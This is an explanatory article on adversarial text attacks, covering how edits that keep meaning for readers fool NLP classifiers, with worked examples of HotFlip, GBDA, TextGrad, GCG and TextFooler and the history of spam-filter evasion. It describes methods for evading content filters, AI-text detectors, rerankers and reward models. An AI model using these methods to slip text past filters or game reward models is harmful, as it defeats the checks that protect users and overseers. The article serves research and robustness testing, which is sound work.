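# Adversarial text: edits that leave the meaning to human readers but change what language models do

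## What counts as changing a text without changing its meaning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake. A text input might be an email sent to a spam filter or a comment that a moderation system scores for abuse. Most research has focused on alterations that change the model's answer without changing what a reader understands. Computer scientists have studied these alterations since the early 2000s, partly because spammers use them and partly because the errors show which features of a text a model depends on.

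*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library for such attacks, gives the example of a film review that reads "Perfect performance by the actor". A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the review positive with 99% probability. Changing "perfect" to "spotless" makes the classifier label it negative with 100% probability, though few readers would think the reviewer now disliked the performance.

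### From words to probabilities

A model computes with numbers, so software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes a network small enough to make the steps easy to follow. A dictionary gave each of 10,000 frequent words an integer, which pointed to a row of 128 numbers. A review of 71 words, about the average in the paper's data, became a grid of 71 rows and 128 columns. The network processed the rows in order, averaged the results and converted the average into probabilities for "negative" and "positive". The larger probability decided the label.

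These probabilities change smoothly as the numbers in the grid change, so calculus applies. The gradient gives how fast the model's error rises or falls as each input number changes. If the gradient for one of the 128 numbers behind "perfect" is 0.5, raising that number by 0.01 raises the error by about 0.005. Engineers compute a similar quantity during training to adjust the model's internal settings and reduce the error. An attacker keeps those settings fixed and changes the input to increase the error.

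An attacker editing a text can't adjust its embeddings directly, because people can only type text. In Papernot and colleagues' network, only about 10,000 points in a 128-dimensional space correspond to words, so a small step away from the point for "perfect" will almost certainly not land on a word.

### The formal condition

Write x for the original text, y for its true label, f for the classifier and x′ for the altered text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, count x′ as a valid adversarial example if

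f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest score that the experimenter accepts. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, compare the model's new answer with its old answer instead, so that their first requirement reads f(x′) ≠ f(x). This makes no difference when the model labelled the original correctly. When it did not, Li and colleagues' formula admits an unedited text as an adversarial example, and Jin and colleagues' formula admits an edit that corrects the model's mistake. Attackers usually avoid the problem by starting only from texts that the model gets right.

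A more serious gap is that neither formula includes the true label of x′. The answer f(x′) is an error only if y is still the right label after the edit, and the similarity score is the only term that bears on that. Both formulas therefore depend heavily on how well Sim tracks what readers understand.

Researchers who attack image classifiers can define an acceptable change more easily. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes a method that takes small steps along the sign of the gradient and, after each step, clips every pixel to within a fixed distance d of its original value. The whole constraint is max |x′ − x| ≤ d, where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. People cannot see the difference when d is small, and *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) uses this bound as its measure of human imperceptibility.

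One can also measure the distance between two texts, but a small distance does not guarantee that they mean the same thing. Changing one letter turns "The plot is not dull" into "The plot is now dull" and reverses the verdict. Distances between word embeddings can mislead too, because ordinary embeddings can place antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" close together, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. Some attacks use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. This helps with single words but does not show whether a replacement suits the sentence around it.

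Text attacks therefore fall back on a program that estimates similarity of meaning. Many of the attacks from around 2020 use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single list of numbers, or vector. If u and v are the vectors for the original and the altered sentence, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both describe this score as an approximation. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) cites a correlation of 0.782 between the encoder's scores and human judgments on a standard benchmark, so the scores account for about 61% of the variation in those judgments. Researchers also choose the threshold. Li and colleagues set it at 0.84, while Morris and colleagues calibrated the threshold in their own attack against readers'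 ratings and arrived at 0.98.

Newer work still relies on automatic scores. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) pairs 16,000 human-written texts with 36 ways of rewriting or disguising text to test detectors of AI-generated writing. On a sample of 2,000 pairs, it measures meaning with another embedding-based score and with ratings from the language model GPT-4o. Three people checked 300 pairs, and the paper reports that at least 92% of the rewrites remained fluent and "topically faithful", which is a weaker requirement than keeping the same meaning.

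### Four conditions that papers often merge

"Without changing the meaning" can cover at least four different conditions. The altered text may look identical to the original. Readers may still take it to say the same thing (a meaning-preserving edit). They may still put it in the same category (label preservation). It may also seem to readers to have been written by a person and not altered by a program (naturalness).

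Papers can easily confuse preserving a text's meaning with making the edits unnoticeable. Li and colleagues present their similarity threshold as a way to make altered texts undetectable to humans, but a good paraphrase keeps the meaning even though readers comparing it with the original can easily see the changes. Jin and colleagues are more careful and list an unchanged human label, the same meaning and fluent language as separate requirements.

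Morris and colleagues' reevaluation gives the clearest example of how an edit can preserve a text's meaning but not its other features. Suppose the task is to classify passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. The new word also looks different from the original and seems odd in an otherwise modern passage.

An edit can leave a sentence sounding natural but change its meaning and its correct label. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates an attack by changing "the best movie" to "the worst movie" in a review. The new sentence is natural, but a classifier that now labels it "negative" is correct, so it is not an adversarial example under the definition above.

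An edited text can keep its label while losing its meaning. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reproduces a review that calls a film "graced with" a social texture and realism that American teen comedies lack. TextFooler, the attack program that Jin and colleagues introduced, changed this to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike" and turned the teen comedies into "childish" ones. Most readers would probably still classify the review as positive, but they would struggle to say what it means and would not believe that a critic wrote it.

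Unlike the other conditions, identical appearance is enough in ordinary prose to meet the rest, because a reader who sees the same words will understand and judge them as before. But a web address with one Latin letter swapped for a Cyrillic letter of the same shape looks identical and leads to a different site, so both its meaning and its correct label (genuine or fraudulent) may change. Also, if a message is clumsy and machine-made, a visually identical copy looks no more natural than the original.

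The conditions that matter depend on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter needs the target to understand it but can accept strange spelling. Tonni and colleagues note that a fake review or phishing email also has to look as if a person wrote it, because readers may dismiss a text that seems computer-altered. Morris and colleagues add that people who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it but do not care, as long as they can read it.

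### Kinds of edit

Invisible characters and homoglyphs (characters that look like others but have different computer codes) come closest to the image case, because readers see no difference on the screen but the model receives different tokens. These edits can be very effective but also easy to undo. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that homoglyphs evaded a detector of machine-written text in 41% of cases, and that converting look-alikes back to Latin letters before tokenization cut this to 2%.

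Misspellings are visible, but they preserve the meaning as long as readers can recover the intended word, which they often can. Roth and colleagues' examples include "f4ntastic" for "fantastic" and the common error "acheive". A single misspelling may also pass for a human typo.

Word substitutions replace a word with a supposed synonym, which an attacker can take from a thesaurus, from words with nearby embeddings, or from another language model's predictions of what might fill the gap. When a substitution changes the meaning, it is usually because the synonym fits a different sense of the word. In their reevaluation, Morris and colleagues collected TextFooler outputs, including one that changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Paraphrases reword a phrase or a whole sentence. They can be fluent and keep the meaning even when few of the original words remain,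 so the number of changed words is a poor measure of whether the meaning has changed.

An attacker can also insert or append text, called a trigger, and leave the original words intact. A universal trigger is a short token sequence that causes the same error when added to many different inputs. Whether a trigger preserves meaning depends on whether one compares only the original passage, which is unchanged, or the whole text, which now contains something extra that a reader may well notice.

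An attacker usually has to search for the particular edit that fools a classifier, because none of these kinds of edit is enough by itself. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tried mild substitutions, spacing changes and a short harmless phrase against a spam classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The classifier's spam probabilities generally stayed high.

### The parts of an attack

In *TextAttack*, Morris and colleagues break every attack into four parts:

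- The goal states what counts as success. It may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen label (a targeted attack). Translation systems allow other goals: Roth and colleagues describe an attack that changed "100F" to "102F" in an English sentence and so made the German translation say "22C".
- The allowed changes determine which variants the program may try.
- The constraints rule out variants that stray too far, for example by requiring the same part of speech or a minimum similarity score.
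- The search method decides which variants to try, and in what order.

There are usually too many variants of a text to test them all. If each word in a 20-word review has 50 options, there are 50²⁰ possible texts, or about 10³⁴. A greedy search, which settles one word at a time and never returns to it, needs about 50 × 20 = 1,000 trials.

Separating an attack's search method from its constraints also makes comparisons fairer. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, a search that recombines promising variants of a text. When Morris and colleagues reran both searches on film reviews under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%, though the genetic algorithm needed over 40 times as many queries to the model. TextFooler's apparent lead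 had come from its looser constraints.

Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack produces the intended error. In Li and colleagues' tests, a BERT news classifier was right on 94.5% of unaltered texts and 19.1% of texts edited by TextFooler. They report an attack success rate of 79.6%, which is close to (94.5 − 19.1) / 94.5, the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturned. *Beyond Global Scalars* instead counts a success when a text fools at least one of several detectors, so its figure is at least as high as the rate for any single detector. Neither definition requires a person to agree that the text kept its meaning.

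A white-box attack can search for edits using the model's internals, including its gradients, while a black-box attack can use only its outputs, sometimes with a confidence score and sometimes just a label. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that a black-box attacker still knows what task the model performs and roughly what kind of data it learned from. That can be enough to train a substitute model, attack it, and try the resulting texts on the real target. The attack is said to transfer if those texts also work on the target, but the effect can be weak. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), TextFooler edits built against a small classifier of long answers lowered GPT-4o's overall performance at judging such answers by only 3%.

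### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers made many of these edits before the research field had a name. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, recorded messages that broke up words typical of spam with stray punctuation or hidden formatting code. Most people could still recognize the words, but simple word filters missed them.

A year later Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest as a game between a filter and a spammer who pays a cost for every change. Their filter, of a type known as naive Bayes, in effect gives each word a score,

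log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)],

and blocks a message when the total is too high. Words that are common in legitimate mail have negative scores, so a spammer can append enough of them to bring the total down without touching the sales pitch. In one setting the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before any attack. It missed all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. A filter that anticipated the spammer's strategy missed 93 and 164. These experiments took for granted that a thesaurus synonym keeps the meaning; the reported results include no check by readers.

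The spammer in that game knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied attackers who knew less. Without any feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the attacker could send test messages, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

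Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field from 2014, when work on imperceptible changes to images brought it wide attention. The image methods did give text researchers a new tool, the gradient of a neural network. Papernot and colleagues used it against their film-review classifier in 2016 and made the network misclassify all 2,000 training reviews by changing about 9 words in 71. The altered reviews were often poor English. One that began "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which no reader would take for praise or think anyone had meant to write. Large language models have since also become targets, and *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies the same standard to attacks on them, requiring the altered text to deceive the model, appear natural and stay close to the original in meaning.

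## Experiments that use the model's gradients

A small step along the gradient turns one image into another, but a small step from a word's embedding almost never reaches the embedding of another word. For example, in a toy model whose embeddings have two numbers instead of hundreds, a word in a review has the embedding (1.0, 0.2). The gradient of the model's error there is (−0.5, 1.0), so the error rises if the first number falls or the second rises. A step of one tenth of the gradient leads to (0.95, 0.30). The model can process that point and would probably do slightly worse on it, but no word has that embedding.

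Rounding to the nearest word can undo a small step. If the only other words are at (0.4, 0.9) and (1.2, 0.1), the word nearest to (0.95, 0.30) is still the one the attacker started with. A step five times as long reaches (0.75, 0.70), which rounds to the word at (0.4, 0.9). But a gradient describes the model only near the point where it was calculated, and that word is far away. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes one workaround, called PEZ. It rounds to the nearest tokens to calculate each gradient but applies the step to the unrounded numbers, so many small steps can add up to a change of word.

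### How HotFlip ranks replacements

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, started instead from the replacements that exist and estimated what each would do. Write e_a for the embedding of the current token, e_b for the embedding of a possible replacement, and g for the gradient of the loss, which is the number that measures the model's error. Then

estimated change in loss = (e_b − e_a) · g.

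In the toy model, moving to (0.4, 0.9) changes the embedding by (−0.6, 0.7), so the estimated change in loss is (−0.6)(−0.5) + (0.7)(1.0) = +1.0. Moving to (1.2, 0.1) changes the embedding by (0.2, −0.1), which gives (0.2)(−0.5) + (−0.1)(1.0) = −0.2. The attacker chooses the first move because they want the loss to rise.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' own formula has no embeddings in it. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that belongs to that character. Replacing a with b removes the 1 in place a and puts a 1 in place b, so the estimated change in the loss J is

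∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

A model finds a token's embedding by multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the embedding table, so ∂J/∂x_b equals e_b · g and the two formulas agree.

The formula needs only one ordinary run of the model (a forward pass) and one gradient calculation (a backward pass) to estimate the effect of every replacement at every position. Trying the replacements one by one would take a forward pass for each, or about 14,000 passes to choose a single change in a 200-character article with a 70-character alphabet.

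Most attacks need several changes, and each one alters the gradient for the next. HotFlip therefore uses beam search. At each step, it runs the model on every partly edited text in the beam, recalculates the gradient and ranks the next changes, then keeps a fixed number of texts with the highest total estimated gains. With ten texts in the beam and up to 20 changes, this takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, compared with 2.8 million forward passes for exact trials. Running the model on an edited text also gives the label the model actually assigns, so the attacker can check whether the attack has worked without relying on the estimate.

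Ebrahimi and colleagues fitted insertions and deletions into the same scheme by treating each as a series of character replacements. An insertion shifts every later character of the word one place to the right, and a deletion shifts them one place to the left. Longer series move the input farther in the input space, so they divided each estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements.

The estimate can be badly wrong for a large jump, because it assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way. A better approximation adds a term for curvature:

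change in loss ≈ d · g + ½ dᵀHd,

where d = e_b − e_a and H is a table of numbers recording how the gradient itself changes from place to place. The first term grows in proportion to the length of the jump and the second in proportion to its square. In the toy model the squared length is 0.85 for the jump to (0.4, 0.9) and 0.05 for the other. Suppose that the loss bends downwards with a curvature of 4 in every direction. The corrections are then −1.7 and −0.1. The favoured word lowers the loss by 0.7 instead of raising it by 1.0, and it serves the attacker worse than the word it beat, which lowers the loss by 0.3.

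For this reason, some later methods use the gradient only to shortlist replacements. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Maloyan and colleagues also describe, takes the replacements with the best estimates at each position, runs the model on a random subset of them, and keeps the one with the best measured loss.

### Results on characters and words

Ebrahimi and colleagues first attacked a network that reads text character by character, which they had trained on 120,000 news articles to sort stories into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters. No edit could produce another word in the vocabulary, because swapping one real word for another is more likely to change the meaning. On a sample of 760 test articles, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence in more than 90% of cases.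 When the threshold was lowered to 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about 8 in a 200-character article. In a report on the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, changing the single letter that turned "mood" into "mooP" moved the article from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%).

A network of this kind has no stored entry for a misspelled word, so it computes a representation from the characters, which may resemble that of an unrelated word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the words with the most similar representations were "moral" and "coral". A person who reads "loral news" can use the context to recover "local".

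Crowd workers then sorted 600 articles by topic, half of them altered, with at least three workers on each. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered articles and 85.71% on the altered ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the edits rarely change the meaning of a sentence. But sorting news into four topics is a coarse test of meaning, since a reader can recognise a business story even if several words are garbled. The result is good evidence that the edits preserve an article's topic, but weaker evidence that readers understood the sentences as before.

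Attacks that changed whole words proved much harder. To attack a classifier of film-review sentences, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 between the two embeddings. They also barred changes to common function words and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changes, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one example, a review called "Enigma" a good name for a deliberately obtuse film, and replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's label.

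Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, got a much higher figure from HotFlip under looser rules. The attack could change a quarter of the words, choosing each replacement from 50 generated by a language model. It fooled a BERT classifier on 56% of the film-review sentences it attacked. The two experiments used different classifiers, but the rules probably account for most of the gap, as they did for TextFooler's apparent lead over the genetic algorithm.

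### Optimising a distribution instead of a text

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) went back to small continuous steps in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, but applied them to probabilities. Their method, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), searches for a probability distribution from which an attacker can draw many adversarial texts. It targets transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2.

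The distribution comes from a matrix Θ, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 give 1.5 million coefficients. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities by taking the exponential of every coefficient and dividing by the sum of the row's exponentials. Guo and colleagues start the coefficients of the original tokens at 12 or 15 and all others at 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000, that gives each original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, so the first samples mostly repeat the original text.

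The attack then has to adjust Θ until samples fool the model, and here the old difficulty returns. Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice. A tiny change in a coefficient usually leaves the sampled text as it was, so there is no useful gradient to follow. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of tokens. For position i and token j, the weight is

w_ij = exp((Θ_ij + r_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + r_iv) / T),

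where r_ij is random noise from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Gumbel, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The noise has a convenient property: picking the token with the largest value of Θ_ij + r_ij is the same as drawing a token with the original probabilities. The "temperature" T sets how close the mixture comes to such a pick. If three tokens have noisy coefficients of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1, but 98%, 2% and almost nothing at T = 0.25.

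The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three words of the toy model, that average is (0.90, 0.33). Again no word has this embedding, but this time it does not matter, because the attacker uses the mixture only to calculate how the loss depends on Θ and draws real tokens after the optimisation.

The quantity that the attack minimises has three terms:

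- The error term is max(φ_y − max φ_k + κ, 0), where φ_y is the model's raw score for the right label and max φ_k is its highest score for any wrong one. If the right label scores 3, the best wrong label scores 1 and κ is 5, the term equals 7. It falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 5, and from then on the other two terms drive the search.
- The fluency term adds up −log p for every token, where p is the probability that a language model gives the token after reading the ones before it. Improbable sequences are expensive.
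- The similarity term is 1 minus BERTScore. This score matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the altered text, using embeddings that take the surrounding words into account, and gives rare words more weight.

GBDA penalizes edits that make the text less fluent or less similar to the original, and two multipliers set the weight of these penalties against the model's error. Because these are penalties rather than prohibitions like HotFlip's word-level rules, GBDA can accept a replacement that damages the meaning if it does enough to mislead the model.

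Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per task. For each text, they ran 100 optimisation steps with ten sampled mixtures per step, then drew up to 100 actual texts, stopping at the first that fooled the model. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 93.0% to 3.0% on long film reviews. GPT-2's accuracy on long film reviews fell from 93.8% to 7.6%.

The average similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder were 0.82, 0.92 and 0.98 in these three cases. Only the last reaches Morris and colleagues' threshold of 0.98. Film reviews probably score well partly because they are long, so most of their words stay the same.

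The paper's sample texts show changes in meaning that a score of this kind can miss. In a news story, "accession talks with Turkey" became talks "with Barcelona", and the classifier moved the story from World to Business. Another edit changed "no assigned value" for pesticide in water to "varying assigned value". Guo and colleagues write that their changes are minimal and preserve most of a sentence's meaning. The edits did change few words, but the second would give a reader a different understanding of pesticide limits. The fluency term has a clearer benefit, since without it the attack produced non-words such as "accessrage".

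A smaller problem is that the target's software may split the text into different tokens from those the attack chose. For example, the attack may choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which print as "juicy", and the software may split the word as "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens. They calculated all their results after converting the samples to ordinary text and splitting that text into tokens again.

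### Transfer by sampling

An attacker can sample an almost unlimited number of different texts from the finished matrix and try them on another model. Guo and colleagues optimised on GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 samples for each original text on BERT classifiers. Accuracy on news topics fell from 95.1% to 8.8% after an average of 107 tries. TextFooler, which attacked BERT directly, reduced accuracy to 12.6% after 357 queries. TextFooler also needs the target model's confidence scores, while sampling from the matrix needs only the target's predicted labels.

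This is a lenient test of transfer, because the attacker can fail a hundred times before succeeding once. A filter that limits or monitors repeated attempts would make the attack harder. The texts used against BERT were also less similar to the originals, with an average similarity on news of 0.69, compared with 0.90 when Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-2 itself. They found that a weaker similarity penalty let the attack transfer in fewer attempts, so an attacker who wants to stay closer to the original needs more attempts.

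Hou and colleagues measured transfer between models without such repeated sampling. Their method, TextGrad, also represents the choice of words as probabilities, and adds a second set of probabilities for which positions to change. It caused errors in the attacked model on 94% to 96% of film-review sentences. The same texts caused errors in other models 50% to 65% of the time.

### Readability, cost and access compared

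Hou and colleagues also ran HotFlip and GBDA against the same BERT classifiers, so the methods can be compared directly. They measured readability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model has for each token. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

| Texts | HotFlip success | GBDA success | HotFlip perplexity | GBDA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
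| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 56% | 86% | 278 | 314 |
| News topics (AG News) | 49% | 70% | 398 | 457 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 54% | 93% | 276 | 290 |
| The same task, smaller collection (RTE) | 46% | 68% | 318 | 471 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 48% | 64% | 301 | 1,473 |

GBDA succeeded more often on every task, but HotFlip's texts were always more predictable, meaning they had lower perplexity. The comparison was not quite even, because HotFlip chose among 50 words that a language model had rated plausible and could change at most a quarter of the text, while GBDA could use the whole vocabulary and had no fixed limit on how much it changed. HotFlip's lower perplexity may be due more to its list of candidates than to its search method.

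Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to what people find fluent. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of an attack that differed only in whether the gradient helped choose candidate words. On pairs of sentences, the version with gradients had the lower perplexity (332 against 359), but three volunteers who ranked the outputs from 1 (most fluent) to 3 found it less fluent, with an average rank of 2.03 against 1.80. They saw only 20 examples, so the difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the gradient favours words for their effect on the classifier, which may lead the attack to choose words that sound less natural.

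Studies disagree sharply on whether readers keep the original label. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers gave the original label to 96.7% of film reviews altered with the gradient's help. When Hou and colleagues asked four people to judge 100 of TextGrad's altered film-review sentences, they gave the original label only 43.5% of the time. There were only two labels, so guessing would have given about 50%, and the readers agreed with the classifier's supposed mistake more often than not. Hou and colleagues presented this as a slight improvement on 39.75% for a rival method, but it means that TextGrad's 94% success rate greatly overstates how often it made the classifier err.

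Differences in the texts used explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used whole reviews and forbade changes to words of praise, blame or negation. Hou and colleagues used single sentences, in which one word may determine the entire verdict. Where Zhang and colleagues did not protect such words, their attack also changed the meaning. In one example, a classifier had correctly judged that "a male has a device near his mouth" follows from a picture caption about a man holding a microphone to his mouth. The attack replaced "mouth" with "home" in the first sentence, and the classifier answered that it might or might not be true, which is correct for the new sentence.

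For short edits, HotFlip needs fewer passes through the model than GBDA. GBDA runs 1,000 mixtures forwards and backwards through both the target and a language model, and has to store its large matrix. Guo and colleagues report that it takes 20 seconds per text, about the same as a black-box attack of the time. On short review sentences, Hou and colleagues measured 11.4 seconds for GBDA and 3.7 for TextGrad. Gradients can also reduce the number of model calls in another kind of search. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, using gradients cut the average from 1,372 to 748.

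Both methods require the target's weights, the internal settings it learned in training. GBDA also needs a language model that splits text into the same tokens as the target. Guo and colleagues had to train one for BERT. Their published code included no such model for RoBERTa or ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, so Hou and colleagues could not test GBDA on either. HotFlip can insert and delete characters, but GBDA can only replace tokens because its matrix has a fixed number of rows.

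### Gradient attacks in 2025 and 2026

The basic methods have changed little, though the models they target are newer and larger. *PivotAttack* (2026) still lists HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad as its examples of white-box attacks on text.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used GCG to attack classifiers built from two families of open models. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model of 6.7 billion parameters than against one about fifty times smaller, so size alone did not guarantee protection. The success rate rose steadily as the attacker used more computation.

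Howe and colleagues' attack appends ten tokens without changing the original words. They built two of their six classification tasks so that the added tokens cannot change the true label, and they checked a random sample by hand in the other four. This is better evidence than a similarity score that the labels stay the same, but it doesn't show that the edited text reads naturally. The search has no fluency term, and a reader would probably notice ten ill-fitting tokens at the end of a review.

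Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied HotFlip to three models that score texts: a BERT-based search model, which finds passages relevant to a query; a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B, which orders the passages a search has found; and a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, which rates a chatbot's answers during training. The attack edited an irrelevant passage to make it rank first, or a poor answer to make it outscore a good one. It succeeded in 100% of cases against the search model, 97.9% against the reranker and 95.3% against the reward model, taking an average of 16, 62 and 94 steps respectively.

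Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps and did not require the edited text to keep its meaning, so these figures do not describe small changes that a reader would accept. They also compared HotFlip with attacks that use no gradients and found that HotFlip was not always more efficient. In one such attack, a language model proposed plausible replacements and the attacker kept those that raised the score. Against the reward model, this attack succeeded in 99.3% of cases and took 49 steps on average, about half as many as HotFlip. HotFlip was faster against the other two models.

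The BERT-based detector of malicious web requests described in *WADBERT* (2026) had limited robustness to a word-substitution attack that used gradients to identify the most important words. The paper also notes that a high similarity score does not guarantee that an altered request is still valid or harmful. If the altered request no longer works, letting it through does no harm.

### What a white-box success can establish

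A successful white-box attack finds permitted edits that change a particular model's answer. If readers confirm that the original label still applies, the attack has shown that the model makes an error on a text close to the original. This helps developers, who have the weights and want to find faults before anyone else does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, call white-box attacks impractical in most real settings but still valuable for internal testing.

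A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. In Hou and colleagues' tests on film-review sentences, HotFlip fooled RoBERTa 23% of the time and ALBERT 18%. TextGrad, with the same source of candidate words and the same limit on changes, fooled them 96% and 94% of the time. Even allowing for the many TextGrad outputs that readers would label differently from the originals, HotFlip had missed a large number of texts that changed the models' answers. Some defences make failed attacks even more misleading, because they make the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the model's errors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and got round seven of them.

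A white-box success also does not show that an outsider, who normally has only black-box access, would find the same text. The available evidence on real attackers comes mostly from computer security in general. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who collaborated with industry, could not identify anyone using gradients in a real attack, and concluded that "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that monitor network traffic, and argues that simple blind changes are more practical there.

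Network traffic differs from text, and an attacker who used gradients might leave no trace of it. Gradient attacks are a greater concern when a filter runs on weights that anyone can download, because an outsider can then calculate the same gradients as the filter's owner. If the owner has retrained the public model and kept the new weights private, the attacker has to build texts on a similar model and hope that they also work against the filter.

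## Experiments that only query the model

An attacker who cannot obtain a classifier's weights may still be able to send it texts and read its outputs. The TextFooler attack of Jin and colleagues needs only this access, provided each output includes a confidence score. The program deletes words to find which ones the classifier relies on, then tries replacements for those words until the label changes.

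### TextFooler on a five-word review

In an invented example, a classifier with two labels gives the review "The acting was truly wonderful" a 0.96 probability of being positive. TextFooler queries the classifier on copies of the review that each leave out one word.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| acting | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| was | 0.96 | 0.00 |
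| truly | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| wonderful | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The score is normally the fall in the probability of the original label. If the deletion flips the label, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the new label, so "wonderful" scores (0.96 − 0.41) + (0.59 − 0.04) = 1.10. The program then drops common function words such as "the" and "was", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. It tries "wonderful" first, then "truly", then "acting".

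TextFooler looks for replacements among a word's nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. Jin and colleagues kept up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Suppose the neighbours of "wonderful" are "marvellous", "splendid", "unreal" and "wonderfully". A part-of-speech filter removes "wonderfully" because it is an adverb. The program substitutes each of the other three into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how similar the result is to the original. Suppose the attacker has set the minimum similarity at 0.80.

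| Candidate | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| marvellous | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| splendid | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| unreal | 0.72 | 0.38, but the program never asks |

"Unreal" would have flipped the label, but the similarity filter rejects it before the program queries the classifier. This rejection is correct, since a reader could take "truly unreal" to mean that the acting was unconvincing. Neither of the other words flips the label, so the program keeps "splendid", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "truly".

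Suppose that, with "splendid" in place, "really" gives a probability of 0.78, "genuinely" 0.46 and "honestly" 0.40, and that all three pass the filters. The last two flip the label. TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closer to the original, so it takes "genuinely" (similarity 0.88) over "honestly" (0.83), although "honestly" lowers the probability further. The attack ends with "The acting was genuinely splendid", which the classifier labels negative. It took 11 queries: one for the original, five for the deletions, two for replacements of "wonderful" and three for replacements of "truly".

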